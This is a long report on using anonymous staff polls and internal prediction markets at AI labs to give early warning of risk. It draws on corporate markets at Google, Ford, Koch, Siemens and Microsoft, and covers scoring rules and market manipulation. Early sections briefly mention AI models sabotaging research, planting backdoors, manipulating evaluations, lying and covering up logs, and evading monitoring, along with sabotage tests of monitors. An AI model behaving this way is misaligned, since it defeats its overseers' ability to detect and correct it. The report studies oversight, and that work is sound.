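# Anonymous polls and internal prediction markets of AI lab staff as an early warning of risk

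## What is proposed, and what lab staff know before others

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta develop frontier models (the most capable of their day), and their employees often see new systems at work months before anyone outside does. One proposal is to ask those employees, regularly and anonymously, what they expect to happen, and to publish only totals or averages of their answers. A lab could do this with a staff poll, which is a fixed set of questions, or with an internal prediction market, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The aim is to warn boards, regulators and the public of a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard while there is still time to act.

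Suppose a lab asked its research staff every quarter how much they expect AI tools to speed up AI progress over the next six months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, suggests a similar question. Suppose also that the median answer is 10% in January 2027, 15% in April and 60% in July, and that the lab releases no new model in between. An outsider who follows published test scores would have seen no change. An outsider who saw the poll results would learn that people who work with the lab's unreleased systems now expect a much larger speedup than they did in April. The staff might be wrong, and the poll wouldn't explain why their answers changed, but the jump would give a regulator grounds to call the lab and ask.

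### Why staff may know first

Much of the head start exists because labs publish test results when they release a model, and by then their own staff may have used it for some time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the AI evaluation group METR, argued in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the release date is therefore a poor time to publish the results. An AI agent good enough at AI research could speed up the lab's internal work, and other capabilities, with their risks, would then arrive sooner than anyone outside expected. Cotra's extreme case comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which the leading company is so far ahead that it sells products slightly better than its rivals' and keeps its best model to itself.

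The public eventually learns of a capability when a model is released, but may never learn of an incident inside the company. Chan and colleagues consider incidents such as an AI system sabotaging an experiment, putting a backdoor into production code or manipulating the result of an evaluation. They rate a count of such incidents as moderately to highly sensitive, because public knowledge of them could undermine confidence in the company's products. Cotra would like to know whether a model in real use inside a lab has ever lied about something important and then covered up the logs, but concedes that companies would find this very embarrassing to report.

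Doubts about safeguards are even less concrete. An engineer may think for months that the monitoring would miss a model that tried to evade it, without ever having an event to report. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, writes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that corporate leaders generally have an incentive to minimise or silence problems. That incentive might keep such doubts inside the company. A lab's official position also doesn't show what its employees think. Anthropic has forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that most of the company's employees need not share that forecast.

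Lab staff presumably don't all know the same things, though. Someone who cleans training data may learn of a security incident at the lab only when the press reports it.

### A question about each kind of risk

Outsiders might want to hear from staff about capabilities, progress on safety, and incidents. A forecast needs a date and a test for the outcome, because nobody can later mark an answer to a question like "Are you worried about our safeguards?" right or wrong.

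For capabilities, a lab could ask: "By 30 June 2027, will our evaluation team have recorded that any of our models, released or not, meets the capability threshold for automated AI research in the safety policy of 1 January 2027?" A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the lab's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a fuller risk report. The team's written record determines the answer. The question includes the policy's date because the lab could otherwise change a "yes" to a "no" by raising the threshold before the deadline.

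A question about safety progress could be "In the oversight test of September 2027, will our monitoring catch at least 90% of the sabotage attempts?" Chan and colleagues describe such a test, in which experimenters instruct a model to subvert ordinary research work and measure the share of attempts that the lab's systems detect. The test has to run in a sealed-off copy of the working environment, which makes it less realistic, and a model told to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

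A forecasting question about incidents could be "Between 1 January and 31 March 2027, will our incident log gain at least one entry, rated serious, in which a model tried to subvert real research work unprompted?" This is the hardest of the questions to get right. Apparent sabotage can come from ambiguous instructions or incompetence, and Chan and colleagues warn that models might evade detection, leaving the count well short of the true number. A lab that monitors little will also log few incidents, so staff who know this would correctly forecast "no", and their forecast would reassure people for a bad reason. It would help to have an outsider audit the log, and to also ask staff whether they themselves saw such an event last quarter. Their answers can't be scored as forecasts, but may be more useful.

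Questions like these are harder to write than they seem. Dan Schwarz, who created Google's current internal prediction market in 2020, told Collier in *Behind the scenes* that writing questions is one of the major bottlenecks in forecasting. He also said that questions about the future of AI are among the hardest, with the best forecasters doing not much better than chance. This is a reason not to expect too much. However, Schwarz was talking about forecasting in general, and lab staff have information that most forecasters lack. We need evidence to tell whether that information makes them better forecasters.

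### Polls, markets and how to score them

A poll counts every respondent once, while a market works through prices. Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), a review by a group of forecasters, describes the standard contract, which pays $1 if the event happens and $0 if it does not. If the contract's price is 30 cents, an employee who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain 20 cents by buying it, and the purchase pushes the price up. Employees who put the chance below 30% sell. Observers read the current price as the group's probability for the event. Companies usually use points instead of dollars, which keeps the mechanism the same but weakens the incentive.

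The difference between a poll and a market matters most when few people know about a problem. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 20 have seen a serious incident that has not yet been logged. Those 20 put the chance of a log entry at 95%, and the other 980 put it at 10%. The poll average is 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.7%, too close to 10% for anyone to notice. In a market, the 20 can keep buying until the price nears 95 cents, if they have enough points and are willing to make the effort. But 20 people with a mistaken theory or a grudge could move the price in the same way. Large trades are also probably easier to trace to a person than one poll answer among a thousand. A poll can show some of what the average hides if the lab also publishes the spread of answers.

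Forecasters use two measures to judge whether a group's probabilities deserve attention, and Schwarz applies both to public markets in Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026). Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a group is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely will happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better.

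Say the staff's average forecasts on the three questions above were 80%, 30% and 10%. The model crosses the threshold, the monitoring falls short of 90%, and a serious incident does enter the log. The outcomes are then 1, 0 and 1:

((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.81) / 3 ≈ 0.31

The staff did worse than someone who answered 50% to everything, who would have scored 0.25. Nearly all of their error came from the incident they missed. Without it, their score would have been about 0.05.

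A good score can also mislead. If serious incidents happen in one quarter out of twenty, staff who answer 5% every quarter are perfectly calibrated, with a long-run Brier score just under 0.05, but their forecasts never signal that an incident is coming. To serve as an early warning, the forecast has to rise before the event. At three questions a quarter, or twelve a year, it would also take a long time to establish a track record from one lab.

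Schwarz also notes that public prediction markets monitor risks people already know about and rarely detect new ones, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders. A market inside a lab partly avoids this problem, since its traders can know things that have never made the news, but somebody still has to think of the risk and write the question. Chan and colleagues recommend that polls include open-ended questions alongside the numerical ones, and the answers might reveal some risks that the question-writers didn't think of.

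### How this differs from whistleblowing

A whistleblower can say what happened and where the documents are, but may lose a career over it. A poll or market combines the judgments of many people without disclosing the facts behind them. Poll respondents risk much less than a whistleblower if the anonymity holds, but a regulator who reads that 40% of a safety team doubts the safeguards doesn't know which safeguard to inspect.

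Most of what a poll would pick up is not something anyone would blow the whistle about. Moderate unease among several hundred people is not a disclosure, and whatever causes it may be legal. The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, expects insiders to flag most risks internally first. A poll could show a board whether staff are doing this or have stopped bothering. It seems most useful as a reason to start asking questions, which interviews and protected disclosures could then answer.

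### Who has asked for something like this

The most detailed request is in Chan and colleagues' paper, which lists fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research. Metric 6 is a survey of staff. For each kind of task, such as coding, designing experiments, analysing data or checking AI-written output, researchers would say how much AI tools speed them up and how many hours a week the tools save. Other sample questions cover how far the tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher and how people's daily work has shifted. The only question that calls for a forecast is about the speed-up in AI progress that staff expect over the next six months. If the safety team reported smaller gains than the team that trains new models, that would suggest capabilities were pulling ahead of safety.

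The paper rates the survey as highly feasible, with response rates and survey fatigue as the main challenge. It acknowledges that people may overestimate AI's benefit while it is new and underestimate it once they are used to it, and that they leave out tasks AI has fully taken over because they no longer think of them as their job. The remaining work, according to the paper, is to design the questions and set up a regular schedule. It recommends that companies use such surveys and that outside organisations help design them, but does not list the surveys among the promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments.

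The paper also rates the survey's sensitivity as low, because the answers are subjective and reveal little to competitors. That reasoning holds for questions about productivity but would not hold for questions about incidents, which the paper treats as much more sensitive. The part of the proposal that labs could most easily accept therefore reveals the least about whether their safeguards work. Metric 6 also does not provide for anonymity or for publishing the results.

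Cotra's request is broader. Labs would publish their highest internal scores on benchmarks (standard tests) every three months, whether or not they had released anything. They would report the share of their code changes that were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. They would answer a survey on how they use AI and how much they feel it speeds up their work, though Cotra leaves open whether managers or staff would fill it in. They would also disclose their most concerning misalignment incidents, cases in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

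For the sensitive items, Cotra suggests that a third party could collect each lab's data and publish an industry total, though with so few labs, people could guess who was behind the number. The alternative is confidential reporting to a government agency, which *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton's written summary of the interview, compares to a central bank's power to demand data from financial firms. Cotra thinks this is better than nothing but prefers publication, because a small agency would struggle to interpret the evidence fast enough and to make others listen. Cotra also finds it plausible that news of a sudden acceleration would leak through uneasy staff anyway. But perhaps the best argument for a published total is that an official, undisputed figure can move policy in Washington or Brussels in a way that rumours at San Francisco parties do not.

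Cotra acknowledges that a useful indicator must come early enough to act on and be solid enough that sceptics cannot dismiss it, and that these requirements conflict. Measured productivity inside a lab is a clear indicator but a very late one. Staff forecasts would come earlier but are much easier to dismiss.

An older proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), suggests that a US government agency regularly interview employees of frontier AI companies. The agency would ask about the most impressive capabilities, the ones of most concern for national security, how far AI is speeding up research, and the company's safety plans and safety culture. Unlike a poll, an interview lets the agency follow up on a worrying answer, but the interviewer also knows who gave it.

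### What labs already run

No lab is publicly known to run an internal market on risk, or a regular anonymous poll about risk with published totals, but some have built part of what they would need. Kubinec, in *Prediction markets*, a December 2025 issue of the newsletter The Deep View, relays a press report that Google and Anthropic both have internal markets where employees bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. These markets could include questions about risk that outsiders cannot see. Most of Google's market is confidential because it concerns company secrets, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Meta staff have been testing an app called Takes, on which they stake points, but TechSpot's *Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app* (2026) describes it as a possible consumer product, with questions about Nvidia's next chief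 executive and the winner of a television quiz.

The nearest thing to a published staff poll on risk is an internal Anthropic survey on whether its model Claude Opus 4.5 could fully automate a junior researcher's job. Chan and colleagues note that Anthropic included the survey in its report on the model. Outsiders have also approached staff directly. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with participants who were promised anonymity, including seven research scientists then at frontier companies and four who had left one. AIWI, a whistleblower-support group, has designed an anonymous survey for employees of six labs.

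There is no complete scheme to study, so the evidence has to come from cases that each resemble part of one: corporate prediction markets, a lab's surveys of its own people, surveys of AI researchers at large, letters with anonymous signatures, bets on public sites, and a safety questionnaire on an oil rig. Three questions apply to each case. Did staff know earlier than people outside? Did they report what they knew truthfully, when they had jobs to protect and perhaps an optimism bias (a systematic tendency to expect outcomes that are good for the employer or the project)? Did anyone with the power to change course act on what they said?

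## Prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch

The most detailed evidence on how well employees forecast their own company's affairs comes from markets that three companies ran between 2005 and 2013. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analysed about 92,600 trades at Google, Ford and the conglomerate Koch Industries. The questions were about deadlines, sales and prices, and none concerned a danger to the public. But many of the traders had some reason to prefer good news, as lab staff would. Both researchers had ties to Google. Cowgill helped to create its markets as an employee and later received funding and data from the company, and Zitzewitz spent part of 2008 there as a visiting scientist.

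### Who traded, and on what

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 hand-picked employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Number of markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Quarterly company objectives | Weekly sales, new car features | Economic data, commodity prices, politics |
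| Rewards | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter, published rankings | Lottery for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
| Mechanism | Employees traded with one another | Automated market maker | Automated market maker |

Google's objectives were measurable goals, such as launching a product by a certain date or reaching a certain number of Gmail users. The markets covered more than 60% of the company-wide objectives. Some of the rest were too confidential for a market open to everyone. Google also chose not to run markets on the objectives that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions, because a forecast of failure might have counted as inside information. A lab's lawyers could raise the same objection to a question about a serious safety incident.

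Google displayed market prices on the home page of its internal website, where executives could see them. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily that it would fail again. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", then announced changes to the search. Google made the hire that quarter. This is only an anecdote, and senior managers at four other companies shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble.

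Ford's sales markets forecast how many vehicles of a given model would sell in a week. Its features markets forecast whether an idea, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in a focus group. Ford later announced that, based on the trading, it had decided against the vacuum cleaner and a branded bicycle carrier.

Most of Koch's questions were about conditions outside the company, such as unemployment and the price of spandex in China. The manager who started the markets also wanted colleagues to get used to thinking in probabilities. Participants averaged 220 trades each, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford.

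### How accurate the forecasts were

Ford offers the cleanest comparison, because it already employed an expert to forecast weekly sales and relied on those forecasts to plan production. Cowgill and Zitzewitz took the market's forecast from just before the expert issued the official one, 11 days ahead of the week in question, and compared both with actual sales. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower. (This is the same calculation as the Brier score, applied to a sales figure instead of a yes-or-no outcome.)

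The comparison rests on only 78 forecasts, for six models over 13 weeks, and the p-value is 0.104. If the market and the expert were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The conventional threshold is less than one in twenty, so the Ford result is encouraging but not firm. The expert also knew things that the traders had missed. The combination of the two forecasts that best fitted actual sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert a weight of 0.38. If the same is true in a lab, staff forecasts would be worth adding to the safety team's assessment, but not substituting for it.

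At Google the market's error was 27% lower than the experts', and at Koch it was 8–9% lower, with p-values of 0.002 or less. But those experts had not made formal forecasts. Google, for example, asked a product manager to divide the possible number of users into ranges that seemed equally likely, and the researchers calculated an implied forecast from the boundaries. Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that the managers may have put less effort into this than Ford's forecaster put into the official forecasts.

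Calibration was good at Google and Koch. Ford's sales markets were also reasonably well calibrated, but its features markets were not. Employees gave middling prices to many features they disagreed about, and almost none of these reached the required level of interest. Ford changed the format after about two weeks, so we don't know whether the traders would have learned from this.

### Optimism, and the people closest to a project

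Google's traders consistently overpriced outcomes that were good for Google. An earlier study of the same markets, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), looked at questions with two possible answers. Employees traded the outcome that was better for Google at an average price of 46%, but it came true only 20% of the time, counting each trade equally. Google's share price more than tripled over the period, so a run of bad luck for the company is unlikely to explain the gap.

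The bias was strongest on whether projects would finish on time, where traders overpriced the good outcome by about 24 percentage points. Their forecasts of demand and product quality showed no statistically significant optimism, and their forecasts of outside news leaned towards pessimism. So employees were most optimistic about the things they controlled. The data are consistent with a mixture of some employees betting on their own deadlines to impress management and others overrating their teams.

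Asking lab staff whether the monitoring will pass its next test is much like asking employees about a project deadline, since some of the people answering built the monitoring. I expect the same bias in their answers. It is less clear which way the bias would push forecasts of capabilities, because an employee who is excited about automated AI research may see crossing that capability threshold as a success. Optimism could then make staff predict new capabilities too early and safeguard failures too late.

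The evidence of optimism at Ford is weaker. Betting on a good outcome there always meant buying, so the researchers couldn't separate optimism from a simple preference for buying over selling. The 2013 draft names both companies, but the abstract of the journal version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, names only Google. (It also refers to Koch as an anonymous "Firm X".)

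The bias in Google's markets had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years. Experienced traders bet against it and made money, while those who did badly tended to stop trading. This is good news for internal markets, but the improvement depended on practice. Google opened 25 to 30 markets each quarter and settled them by the end of it. At three risk questions a quarter, a lab would need more than 22 years to settle as many as Google did. It could give traders practice sooner by adding ordinary questions about deadlines and test scores. Google also ran markets on film reviews and petrol prices, and trading in these rose and fell with trading in the serious ones. But skill at forecasting deadlines may not carry over to rare incidents.

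#### What insiders did with their knowledge

Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew which Google employees worked on the project that a market was about, and they used a staff survey to identify those employees' friends. Project members and their friends together made about 10% of the trades. They took the optimistic side more often than other traders did, although the difference is statistically significant only for the friends. They made no systematic profit. Their estimated returns were one to three percentage points lower than other traders', but the difference was not statistically significant. If project members knew more than their colleagues, either they did not trade on that knowledge or their optimism offset its benefit.

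Engineers as a group did much better, earning returns about nine points higher than other staff. Employees at the Mountain View headquarters and those who had been at Google longer were less optimistic. The researchers conclude that a larger group of knowledgeable colleagues, with less at stake in the project, pushed prices back towards realistic levels.

A lab could apply this by polling people who work close to a safeguard but did not build it, as well as those who did. Suppose the builders are 20 points too optimistic and everyone else is right. If the builders make up 10% of respondents, they shift the poll's average by only 2 points. If the lab polls only the builders, the average is off by the full 20. However, Google was unusually open with its own staff at the time. A lab that keeps sensitive work within small teams may have few colleagues who know enough to disagree.

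### New hires, share prices and equity

Cowgill and colleagues found that recent hires were more optimistic than other employees. Most had come straight from university, and they may have taken official targets too literally, not realising that Google advised teams to set objectives they would meet about 65% of the time. At a lab that hires quickly, the average answer could become more reassuring from one quarter to the next only because more of the respondents are new. Publishing results by length of service or following the same people over time would help, provided the groups are large enough to protect anonymity.

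Optimism also rose with Google's share price. After a day on which the shares rose by 2%, a fairly ordinary movement, the overpricing of good outcomes was 4.4 percentage points larger. Cowgill and Zitzewitz put the effect at 3 to 4 points, and it faded within about a day. A change of mood is the more likely explanation, because the forecasts should have stayed higher if real news about Google's projects had raised the share price.

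Neither study compared employees by how much stock they owned, so we can't tell whether owning equity makes people optimistic or whether a rising share price makes all employees more optimistic. Staff at companies with listed shares, such as Meta or Google DeepMind's parent, are in a directly comparable position. At a lab whose shares do not trade daily, a funding round might have a similar effect, so it would be sensible not to run a poll that week. Still, a 4-point swing would not hide a jump in staff forecasts from 15% to 60%.

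Whether forecasts are published may matter more than the mood of the staff making them. Google's prices stayed inside the company, so a pessimistic trade could embarrass a manager but was unlikely to move the stock. If a lab published alarming forecasts by its staff, the respondents' own shares might lose value. That gives them a motive to understate the risk, even anonymously, because they would benefit whether or not anyone could identify them. In a poll of 1,000 people, though, changing one answer by 50 points moves the average by only 0.05 points, so one person has little reason to do it. I would worry less about people deliberately shading their answers than about hundreds of them finding it a little easier to believe that things are going well. In a market, one determined shareholder could move the price much further.

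### Desk neighbours and shared mistakes

Google had data on exactly where its employees sat, and they moved offices about every 90 days. Cowgill and colleagues used this to test whether employees picked up opinions from the people around them. If a colleague who sat ten feet away had bet on an outcome, an employee was 12–20% more likely to be on the same side of a trade. The similarity weakened as the distance between desks on the same floor grew. Employees on different floors of the same building did not trade any more similarly than employees in different cities.

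To test whether Google had simply seated like-minded people together, the researchers compared each trader's bets with those of people who sat nearby three months before the trade, at the time of the trade and three months after it. The trader's bets resembled those of past and present neighbours but had little in common with those of future ones, so the agreement seems to have developed after people began to sit together. Working relationships had a smaller effect, and friendship did not predict similar trading. The researchers caution that many of the questions were peripheral to people's jobs. Employees may discuss such things only with people sitting nearby, and talk about their main work with a wider circle.

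A staff poll with 1,000 answers therefore contains less information than 1,000 independent opinions. Suppose staff sit in groups of ten, and the errors of any two people in a group have a correlation of 0.3. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the poll is as precise as one of 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 270 independent people, which is still a useful sample. An error that the whole company shares is a bigger danger, because adding respondents doesn't reduce it. Neighbours may also agree because they share useful news, and the study measured whether people traded alike, not whether they were wrong together. A lab could at least report how much its teams' answers differ.

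Google's traders also selected themselves. In the earlier study, only 1,463 of the 6,425 people with an account ever made a trade. They were more likely than other employees to be programmers, and almost four times as likely to be on the company's poker mailing list. This self-selection might help accuracy, but it makes the market price a poor measure of what the staff as a whole believe.

### How the market scoring rule works

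An employee who wanted to buy in Google's markets needed a colleague who wanted to sell. If only a few people understand a question, there may be nobody to trade with. Ford and Koch avoided this problem with software that always quotes a price and accepts any trade. The software used the logarithmic market scoring rule, invented by the economist Robin Hanson.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) extends a rule for paying a single forecaster to many forecasters. A logarithmic scoring rule pays a fixed amount plus b × ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened and b sets the size of the stakes. Forecasters maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe. Hanson lets anyone replace the current forecast with a new one, receiving the score for the new forecast and paying the previous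 person's score. The payments in between cancel out, so the operator's cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people take part.

Trading software usually presents the same rule as shares. A "yes" share is the standard contract, priced in points, and a "no" share is its mirror image. The software keeps a running total:

C = b ln(e^(yes/b) + e^(no/b))

Here "yes" and "no" are the numbers of shares that traders hold. A trader pays whatever amount the purchase adds to C. The price of a "yes" share is e^(yes/b) / (e^(yes/b) + e^(no/b)). With b = 100, a trade works as follows:

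1. Nobody holds any shares at the start, so C = 100 ln 2 ≈ 69.3 and the price is 50%.
2. An employee buys 50 "yes" shares. C rises to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1) ≈ 97.4, so the employee pays about 28.1 points.
3. The price is now e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) ≈ 62%.
4. If the event happens, the employee collects 50 points and has gained 21.9. If not, the employee has lost 28.1.

The shares cost an average of 0.56 points each, because the price rises during the purchase. An employee who believes the chance is 62% and wants to maximise expected points would buy exactly this many shares.

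The operator can lose at most 69.3 points. Suppose traders buy "yes" shares until the price is almost 100%, and they turn out to be right. The operator owes 1 point per share and has collected C − 69.3. As the number of shares grows, C approaches that number, so the loss approaches 69.3 points. The operator gives up these points in exchange for the traders' information, which a lab can easily do when the market uses points. Hanson stresses in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the rule still works when few people trade, because it acts as an automated market maker with many traders and as an ordinary scoring rule with only one.

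### What a manipulator pays

Suppose the question is whether a lab's monitoring will pass its next test, and the true chance is 50%. A manager who wants the board to see a higher number buys the 50 "yes" shares above, which lifts the price to 62%. The manager spends 28.1 points, with an expected loss of 0.5 × 28.1 − 0.5 × 21.9 = 3.1 points. A colleague who knows the true chance can then buy 50 "no" shares for 21.9 points, which returns the price to 50%. The colleague gains 28.1 points if the monitoring fails and loses 21.9 if it passes, so the manager's expected loss of 3.1 points becomes the colleague's expected gain.

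The reward for correcting a manipulated price is larger when the price is further from the truth. If the real chance of passing is 30%, the manager's expected loss is 13.1 points, and a colleague who moves the price from 62% to 30% can expect to gain 21.3 points. If the manager had never traded, the colleague would have moved the price from 50% to 30%, for an expected gain of 8.2 points. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) builds a theory on this effect. In its model, a manipulator whose aims are uncertain can make prices more accurate on average, because traders can make more money by becoming informed.

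This only works if the colleague notices and cares about points, and the larger correction takes about 73 of them. The manager, however, may not mind losing. Google's prizes came to about $25–100 per active trader each quarter, and a project's survival could easily be worth more than that to the person in charge. Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, analyse a manipulator who doesn't care about losses. In their model, the manipulator imitates a trader who has received very good news, so the other traders can't tell the difference. They propose limiting how far the price can move in one trade.

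A larger b raises the number of points needed to manipulate the price, but it does the same for honest warnings. With b = 100, the 20 employees who have seen an unlogged incident need about 289 points between them, or 14 each, to move the price from 10% to 95%. With b = 1,000, they need about 145 each. A lab that sets b very high to stop one manager from manipulating the price could easily prevent these 20 employees from using the market to warn it.

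### What happened when researchers tried it

In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some traders a reason to push the price away from the truth. Prices were no less accurate than in markets without manipulators, apparently because the other traders allowed for the bias when they decided which offers to accept. The result is reassuring, but the experiment built on a design from Plott and Sunder (1988), whose main findings mostly failed to replicate in a larger study, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020). Markets in that study did pool information well when the researchers combined features of the original experiments differently, so the details of the design seem to matter a great deal.

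By contrast, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that experimental manipulators with plenty of money and no goal other than manipulation could make prices uninformative and mislead the people who relied on them. Porter worked on both experiments, so the difference more likely reflects the manipulators' resources and determination than a dispute between rival camps.

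Informed traders can also distort a market even when they don't want to influence any decision. Chen, Reeves and colleagues show in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* that the scoring rule rewards honesty from someone who trades once, but someone who can trade again may sometimes profit by waiting or bluffing. A bluffer trades in the wrong direction, lets others follow, and then bets against them at a better price.

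Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested such predictions in laboratory markets that ran on scoring rules. They varied whether people traded in a fixed order or whenever they liked, and whether their pieces of information were complementary, meaning worth more together than separately. Theory predicts more delay and bluffing when the information is complementary. With a fixed order, complementary information did lead to more delay and slower pooling of information, but not to more bluffing. With free trading, the predictions failed. Overall, prices were more accurate with a fixed order than with free trading.

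Information about AI risk may often be complementary. For example, one engineer might know that the monitoring ignores a certain type of log, and another might have seen a model write to that type of log for no clear reason. Neither fact is very alarming alone. A lab could copy the fixed order by asking staff to update the forecast in turn, though this would make it harder to hide who made each change.

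### Why thin markets are weaker

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on a real public site rather than in a laboratory market, where a few students usually trade on artificial clues. They selected 817 markets on Manifold, where people at the time traded in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. In each market they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or did nothing. No price change cost them more than the equivalent of $2.

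Immediately afterwards, the markets they had pushed up were priced 10 points higher than those they had pushed down. Other traders had closed only 25% of this gap after a week and 31% after 30 days, and more than half of it remained after 60 days. A smaller follow-up in 110 markets with a currency convertible into dollars gave broadly similar results over about a week, so the distortion also persisted when traders used real money.

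In markets with more traders than the median, 33% of the push had disappeared after a week, compared with 17% in the other markets. The p-value for this difference is 0.056, and markets with more traders may also differ in other ways. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% had disappeared.

Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests why. Each trader has a limited budget, so a small group may be unable to reverse a price change even if everyone in it disagrees with the new price. Traders also learn from the price, so someone who sees it rise may assume the buyer knew something and have less reason to bet against it. In the simulations, traders who base their beliefs entirely on the price don't correct it at all.

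Inside a lab this second problem could be worse, because the buyer really might know something. It would probably help to ask outside forecasters the same questions and show their answers next to the staff price. On Manifold markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, the price moved back by 47% of the push within a week, compared with 23% on the rest, though this difference is also only marginally significant. However, the pushes in this experiment were small enough to look plausible, and traders might respond faster to a jump of 30 points.

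Someone with enough influence could manipulate the outcome instead of the market price. *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds* (Bulusu, 2026) describes research that found unusual bitcoin trading just before five-minute bets on its price settled. An employee who had bet against a serious incident could similarly delay the log entry until after the deadline. This is another reason to have outsiders audit the log.

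Even a market that nobody manipulates can fail if the people who read its prices don't trust them. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, had participants act as managers who could base their decisions on market prices. When the market might contain manipulators, the managers relied too little on the prices, and they chose worse policies even when nobody had manipulated the market. A board could likewise dismiss a correct warning because it knows that its staff hold equity and that only a few dozen of them trade.

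## Markets that foresaw missed deadlines, and why companies closed them

Companies have used internal markets to forecast whether a project will be ready on time. Of the questions they have put to these markets, this one is the most similar to a question about a lab's safeguards. The traders work on the project themselves, and management has usually said that it is on track, so a low price shows everyone that the traders disagree. Siemens and Microsoft both ran such markets, and the forecasts seem to have been good. Microsoft's product groups stopped using them anyway, and most other companies that tried internal markets also gave them up. Their reasons matter for labs, which could drop a staff poll just as easily.

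### Siemens

In 1997 Gerhard Ortner ran a market at Siemens on a software project that occupied about 200 employees for six months. *The Application of Prediction Markets to Business* (Schrieber, 2004) summarises the case from Ortner's 1998 report. Sixty people traded, each staking 100 Austrian schillings (about €7) of their own money, though the organisers guaranteed them 200 schillings for taking part.

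Almost three months before the deadline, the price of a contract on the completion date implied a two-week delay. A month before the deadline, the contract that paid out if the project finished on time was worth almost nothing, while management's planning methods still showed on-time delivery as feasible. The project finished two weeks late.

This is good evidence that staff can know first, but it comes from only one project. Software is also late so often that someone who always bet against the deadline would do well. But the traders correctly predicted the length of the delay so early, which is harder to explain that way.

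The managers may also have already expected delays. Hanson (2007), in *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, argues that people tend to name completion dates that are too early, and that bosses like software managers who do this because an ambitious date signals ability. The official plan at Siemens may have been a target that few people expected to meet. If few people at a lab believe its assurances about its monitoring, a poll would partly record what managers already suspected. That could still help a board or a regulator, who hear only the assurances.

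Schrieber's summary reports no change of plan in response to the price. Siemens barred first-line managers from trading because they could have caused the outcome they bet on.

### Microsoft

In August 2004 a manager in Microsoft's testing organisation asked Todd Proebsting, a Microsoft researcher, to find out when the manager's team would finish a piece of software for the company's own programmers. It was officially due in November. According to *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007), Proebsting offered six contracts on the finish date: before November, November, December, January, February, and later than February. He gave about 25 traders $50 each to bet with. They included members of the team, other developers, managers from related teams and some of the programmers who would use the software.

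The only accounts of what happened next are anecdotes. The trading firm Keyrock, in a retelling that does not name the project, wrote that the price of on-time delivery at Microsoft fell to almost zero within minutes. Inkling Markets (2006), a company that sold prediction-market software, recalled a talk in which Proebsting said that the traders' doubts were scary but allowed the team to cut features and meet the deadline. If that is right, it is the best example here of a warning that arrived in time. But Inkling had an interest in telling the story, and the company did not say how much the team cut or whether managers were already considering the cuts.

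The first-hand evidence covers more projects in less detail. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007), a set of slides by one of the people who ran the company's later markets, lists twelve markets on schedules in six product groups. Berg calls them extremely accurate, "sometimes uncannily so". The outcome with the highest price usually happened, and when it did not, an adjacent one usually did. But with six possible dates, a random guess would land on or next to the right one 44% of the time, so being close is weak evidence of accuracy. Berg also concedes that there was too little data to score the markets properly, and often no official forecast to compare them with.

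The successes are probably also better known than the failures. A 2004 post on Econlib warned that the best stories came from the most enthusiastic supporters, and Inkling Markets (2007) noted that press articles usually cited the same few companies.

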